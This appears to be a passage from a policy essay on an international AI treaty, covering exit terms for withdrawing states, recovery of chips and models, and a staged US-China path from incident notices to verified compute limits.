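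Four months' notice is less reassuring if the danger is another signatory. A state with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP about seven hours after its notice expired. The other signatories would need to use the notice period to prepare, or to make sure the chips were no longer available.

The draft treaty takes the second approach, because it aims to stop anyone, including former members, from building superintelligence. A departing state would go through 12 months of certification and lose its AI infrastructure. Chips that need a renewable licence, or data centres in third countries, could make this easier to enforce. The remaining members would be safer, but some governments might refuse to join on those terms. A member that wanted to leave might also expel the inspectors and keep its chips rather than follow the procedure.

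Other designs need different exit terms. Under reciprocal warning, a notice of withdrawal is a warning, so the departing state could keep its chips. In a non-proliferation agreement, members would want to recover or disable any chips they had supplied to that state in return for restraint, to avoid repeating what happened with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and kept its nuclear plants. Many governments don't recognize that withdrawal, but this did not stop North Korea from building bombs.

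Models are harder to recover than chips because inspectors can't confirm that a state has deleted every copy. Exit terms for models therefore have to take effect before a state leaves. A club could keep its models at guarded sites and let other countries use them only through a connection it could cut off. A halt would ideally prevent the most dangerous models from being built, though a departing state would still have its older models and its researchers' knowledge.

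### From incident notices to verified limits

Like Baker, the draft treaty's drafters would start with modest steps, in their case transparency and confidence-building. For the United States and China, a plausible path has five stages:

1. **Incident notices.** Both governments define an incident, name the officials responsible and practise using the channel. This could stall if they can't agree on a definition, or if one side discovers that the other has hidden a serious accident.
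2. **Joint technical work.** Engineers from both countries try to defeat monitoring equipment at a mock data centre. Export controls could prevent them from sharing the equipment, and security agencies might forbid their experts to take part.
3. **Declarations.** Each side lists its largest data centres and begins to count new chips. This stage could stall if one side's intelligence agencies think the list is incomplete but won't reveal how they know.
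4. **Monitored warning.** Instruments at the listed sites confirm that operators declare their large training runs. The fear of spying is likely to be the main obstacle here.
5. **Verified rules or limits.** The parties add safety rules, and perhaps a ceiling on training. A leader that still expects to win would probably stop before this point, and the US Senate might stop it anyway.

The US and Chinese governments are at the start of the first stage. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, April 2025) recommended a leaders' summit that covered AI, a dialogue on its military uses, and more technical experts in unofficial talks. The leaders have since met and, by the American account, reached an understanding on military AI. The unofficial talks may now be the most useful of the three, since they could prepare for joint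 technical work without waiting for a treaty.

A gradual approach would give trust time to develop, but it may be too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but only began inspecting each other's missiles 25 years later. The draft treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^22, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Counting new chips is therefore worth starting before the earlier stages are complete.
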